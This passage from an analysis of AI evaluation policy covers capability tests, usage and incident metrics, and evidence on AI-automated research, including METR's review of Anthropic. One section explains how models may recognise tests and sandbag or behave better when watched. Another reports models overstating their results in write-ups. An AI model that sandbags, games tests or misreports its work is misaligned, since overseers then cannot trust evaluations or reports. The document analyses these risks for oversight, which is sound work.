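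The promised response can be modest, such as repeating the security tests and reopening the budget plan within 30 days. That commitment still prevents officials from noticing a milestone and doing nothing, and it is much easier to keep than a promise to stop all AI development when a score passes some level, which a government may well break.

The right trigger also differs between policies. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do, even before anyone sells it, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are. Help for workers can depend on actual job losses and wages, but governments need to start preparing it earlier, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once,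 there might be too few new jobs for retraining to be enough.

### Use, productivity and incidents

A capability test can't distinguish the Slow Burn scenario from Open Frontier, because both get the lowest score for capability. It also can't distinguish Augmented Growth, a boom in which people keep their jobs, from Transformation Economy, a boom in which they lose them, because AI can do much the same work in both. The scenarios in each pair differ in how people use the systems and what happens as a result. The Government Office for Science mostly assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but it concedes that law, culture or the price of computing could keep use low. None of its five scenarios is built around high capability with low use, so tracking use is the only way to notice that outcome.

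User counts alone don't measure AI's effect on work. They treat a person who asks for a recipe once a week the same as a firm that has an AI agent do its accounts. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of the Danish labour market cited by Sarma and colleagues found minimal effects up to early 2024. Better measures would include how often people use AI for each kind of task, how long agents work before someone checks them, and what they have permission to change. AI companies hold much of this information, and RAND wants them to publish it alongside their test results.

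Productivity needs its own measurements because people misjudge it. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about late 2026. The programmers' misjudgement is the more lasting result, since many claims about AI's usefulness still rest on users' own estimates.

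Incidents can reveal combinations of capability, permission and propensity that no test covered. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved weak containment as well as the models' skill. Incident counts would also help to tell Slow Burn, where defences mostly keep up, from Open Frontier, where they don't. They need a denominator:

incident rate = incidents / agent runs

If incidents double while runs triple, the incident rate falls by a third, but the harm still doubles. A new duty to report can also raise the count even if the systems haven't changed. An agency should therefore record how serious each incident was, how it became known and what would have prevented it, and include near misses.

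All these measures arrive late. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. AI may spread much faster, but a finance ministry can still wait for a few quarters of data before it revises a forecast. A biosecurity agency has to act before the first incident, so it has to rely on capability tests even though they are weak evidence of how people will use the system.

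## How to tell that a milestone has been reached

A biosecurity agency that has to act on capability tests needs to know whether a result shows that a system has a capability, that the system lacks it, or only that nobody can rule it out any longer. These conclusions are often confused in public statements, although each needs different evidence.

### Showing, ruling out and failing to rule out

On Harding and Sharadin's account, reliable success under one setup, without memorised answers, shows a capability, but failure under many setups doesn't rule it out. A failed test counts against the capability only as far as the test would have brought it out. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability, and the model then fails a test that would have revealed it with probability e. The chance that the model has it anyway is

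0.3 × (1 − e) / (0.3 × (1 − e) + 0.7)

With thorough elicitation, say e = 0.9, the chance falls to 4%. With e = 0.5 it is still 18%, which is too high to be reassuring if the ability is making a biological weapon. A failure at an easier step that the ability depends on, or a design feature that makes the ability impossible, is a better reason to rule it out.

The third conclusion describes the state of the evidence more than the system. An argument that the system had not reached the milestone no longer holds, but nothing has yet shown that the system has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse for this reason. It had not determined that the model was past the relevant threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It added filters for weapons-related conversations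 and stronger protection against theft of the model. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, did not get these safeguards because Anthropic could still rule the capability out.

Common faults in testing affect the three conclusions differently:

| Fault | "It can" | "It can't" | "We can't rule it out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | A success still counts | A failure may be the tester's fault | May be true only because the testing was poor |
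| Saturated test | Shows the tested skill, perhaps not the harder one in the threshold | The test can no longer support this | Often the reason for saying it |
| Model recognises the test | A success still counts | The model may have held back | Becomes the honest conclusion if nobody can check for this |

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates the middle row. According to Benzinga (2026), the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. When every new model nearly passes a test, researchers can't use it to show that the next model falls short.

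A developer can also be right that a milestone has not been reached but base that conclusion on poor evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, it found that the company had relied on a small, coarse staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own later tests and because, after the model's release, nobody had reported the model automating any key field. Months of public use without such a report are good evidence that a model lacks the ability, but they come too late to inform the decision to release it.

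### When a model recognises the test

Tests have recognisable features, such as tidy files, a fictional company with an odd name, or a computer with no real users. A model that detects it is being tested may deliberately perform worse than it can (sandbagging), which would lead evaluators to underestimate its capability. It may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would lead them to misjudge its propensities.

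Some simple arithmetic shows how large the second error could be. If a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, then

misbehaviour seen in testing = (1 − r) × misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test

If a model recognizes 80% of its test runs as tests and behaves well in all of those, one bad run in 1,000 during testing means one in 200 in real use. But nobody knows the actual percentage. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, but it may also notice without writing so.

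Evaluators can compare results on artificial tasks with results on tasks copied from real use, or check whether a model passes hard questions but fails easy ones. They can also train a copy of the model to do the task, since a copy that improves after very little training probably had the ability already. The developer holds some of the necessary evidence. METR (2025) put an "assurance checklist" to OpenAI, and the company's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading, though this helps only if the answers are true. A model's awareness that it is being tested also came up when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Such awareness weakens safety arguments most when they rely on the model's good behaviour.

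### What it means to automate AI research

AI research is a hard case for judging whether a milestone has been reached, and probably the most important one. To do it alone, a system would have to know the field, learn from weeks of failed experiments, reason about unsolved problems, and keep working without supervision.

Under partial automation, AI does some of the research and people do or direct the rest, so progress would suffer badly if the people left. Under full automation, AI could run the whole cycle, from choosing a question to training the improved model, at least as well as the people could. A company could reach full automation and still keep its researchers to check the work.

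Neither term measures how fast AI is improving. Partial automation can speed up research greatly, and METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking this in its review of the February report. Full automation might add less than people expect if the research has to wait for computer chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the same distinction to separate two questions: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson takes the evidence of autumn 2026 as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect runaway acceleration after it.

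### Counting the work that AI does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If they applied the same standard in both months, the rise is too large to dismiss. But they may overrate work by a model like themselves, and the percentage does not measure how important the work was.

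The share also can't be converted directly into speed. If the 26% refers to the time people would have needed, and Claude does that part instantly, research would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the overall pace, the other 74% would also have to go about one and a half times as fast, with people leading it and AI helping.

OpenAI measures how much effort AI agents put in at its research organisation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. As late as June 2026, the agents were putting in less effort than the people. But a day an agent spends on a bad idea adds as much to the total as a day spent on a good one.

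Code is easier to count than research and about as easy to misread. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) worked out what it could mean for research. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and code output rises by a factor M, a standard economic model gives

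gain in research output = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers get 2.83 times as much done. This calculation counts a line of AI-written code as worth as much as an older line and leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of the job.

A randomised trial would avoid these assumptions, but AI has become too useful for such a trial to work well. When METR (2026) repeated its study of programmers, some avoided work that they might have to do without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The result is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps. Surveys have a different weakness. People with AI tools take on extra tasks because the tools do them quickly, so they can honestly report a large gain in speed on work that hardly mattered. METR (2026) tried to address this by asking separately about speed and value.

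### Asking models to invent something

Epoch AI tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026. Two models had to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

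This is useful evidence against full automation by those two models, since a system that could replace a research team should manage more than 15%. It doesn't rule the capability out, because the experiment covers only one problem and one budget, and Epoch AI chose as its target a method that had worked. Most human researchers who try to improve training don't find such a method either, so a fair baseline would include people who tried and failed. The overstated write-ups may matter more in the long run, because a laboratory that lets AI both run its research and report on it would have trouble telling how well the research was going.

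The result is also compatible with TasteVal, in which a newer model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Partial automation may look much like this for a while, with systems that are excellent at improving existing solutions but poor at finding new kinds of solutions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the company's models are improving faster. The most complete summary of its design is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free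 tokens.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

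The direction seems fairly secure, but the size of the speed-up depends on the curve the designers assume, as it does for the original index. The shape of the rise is also disputed. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous forum user redraws METR's graph and finds that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits quite well. The difference matters because a jump need not happen again, whereas faster growth may continue.

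Outsiders could not have settled this for themselves. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single step and otherwise unchanged progress. The internal models are what make that story hard to sustain. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again.)

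METR is less certain about the cause than about the pace. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation, but other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers for this to be true. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument goes roughly like this:

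1. A model's capability grows with the computation used to train it and with better methods, which make each unit of computation go further.
2. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four without faster growth in computation, methods have to contribute three. Methods must therefore improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times if they used to contribute two thirds of the progress.
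3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.
4. As researchers use up the easy ideas, even more labour is needed to keep up the pace.

Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, a gain equivalent to about ten times the labour, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. This match supports the estimate less than it seems to, because METR's own work shows how unreliable such reports are. The calculation based on lines of code gave a gain of only 2.83 times, but it was for an earlier quarter and covered only coding.

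The third step holds computation for experiments fixed, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is a mistake. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has every reason to buy more chips to test them. In the model that Tadepalli uses,

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit, which makes AI's share 44% (55% of METR's 80%). Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. But Anthropic might not have needed the extra chips without the AI, in which case AI deserves some credit for them too. Anthropic's threshold depends on how the credit is divided, which can't be determined from the data.

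None of this is full automation. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### What falling loss can add

A second line of evidence is pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which developers measure before reinforcement learning begins. It is attractive because developers can't get the prompt wrong and the model has no obvious test to recognise. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

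OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same held-out text, taken from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

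A fast fall shows that OpenAI's base models are improving quickly, but not why. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers an explanation other than AI doing the research. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human progress at once. The writer doesn't claim to know this but thinks the analysis should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems fair, since a company that is catching up will slow down once it has caught up, while one whose AI is improving its research may not.

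Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also reports a worry that the sharp bend is an artefact of the measurement. It notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

A regulator who measured only loss, even perfectly, would miss much of what a finished system can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

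The opposite discrepancy appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but Epoch AI's and METR's indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, two base models that predict text equally well could gain very different amounts from reasoning for longer. Loss is therefore useful for detecting changes in pace, but no loss value shows that a model has or lacks a particular ability.

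### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's policy, as revised in July 2026, sets a two-part threshold for AI research. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of the research must plausibly be the cause. The first part can therefore be met before the company has observed any such progress, if it expects it.

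In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement therefore came close to ruling out a factor of 2, although the evidence did not rule it out.

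METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

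Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November to say that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This is defensible under the threshold's wording. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say with confidence whether the observed figure is above or below two. Waiting for certainty would also defeat the purpose of an early warning. METR (2026) observes in a note on measuring AI research that acceleration in capabilities is a lagging measure, because it becomes visible only after a model has the capabilities.

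Anthropic said that it expected the change, which is a stronger claim than saying it could not rule the change out, but is still a forecast and not a demonstration. A declaration based on a forecast is hard to prove wrong unless the forecast includes a number and a date. On dprkay's figures, AECI is rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 at the earlier pace. Over the next six months, it would rise by about 15 points at the new pace and about 8 at the old one. If Anthropic had published such a prediction with its declaration, outsiders could have seen by May 2027 whether the expectation was sound.

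### Who should declare it when the evidence is withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic gains, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could accelerate other developers.

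That reason deserves some weight. If the worry is that AI progress is already too fast, publishing details that would speed it up would make the problem worse. But the reason is also convenient, since a company with no concern for safety would want to hide the same data from its rivals. A reader can't tell from the redactions which motive was behind them. METR was at least able to say that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it, which is more than most outside reviewers get to do.

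OpenAI judged the trade-off differently when it published its loss curve. Pachocki acknowledged that the data would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). So companies can publish at least one sensitive measure of progress, although a curve showing how fast a company is moving reveals less than an account of how it makes that progress.

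METR's independence had limits too. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computation between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but an auditor is in a weak position when it depends on the goodwill of the company it reviews. Governments' own evaluators have had similar trouble. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

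Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full assessment. Legislators could then question Anthropic about the evidence without publishing it. The public would still have to trust someone else's reading of a secret document, as it does with the government's classified cyber threshold, but that person would no longer need Anthropic's permission to read it.

It makes sense to check a developer's claim more carefully when it says a threshold has not been met than when it says one has. A developer that declares a threshold met usually takes on extra duties, so there is little reason to make it wait for an outsider to agree, although a company that is selling shares may also like to appear powerful. Declaring a threshold not met excuses the developer from those duties, so outsiders most need to check that claim. Anthropic's August statement was a claim of this kind, and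 it was the one that looked weakest once METR had read the private version.

The meaning of the threshold should be fixed in advance, along with the measure, the baseline and the rule for dividing credit between AI and other causes. Anthropic revised its wording in July, and METR was judging the result by November, which left little time for anyone else to find the ambiguities. If evidence is too sensitive to publish immediately, a company could deposit an unalterable copy with the evaluator and agree to release it after, say, eighteen months. By then the evidence would have lost much of its commercial value, and the company would know from the start that people would compare its public statements with what it had known.
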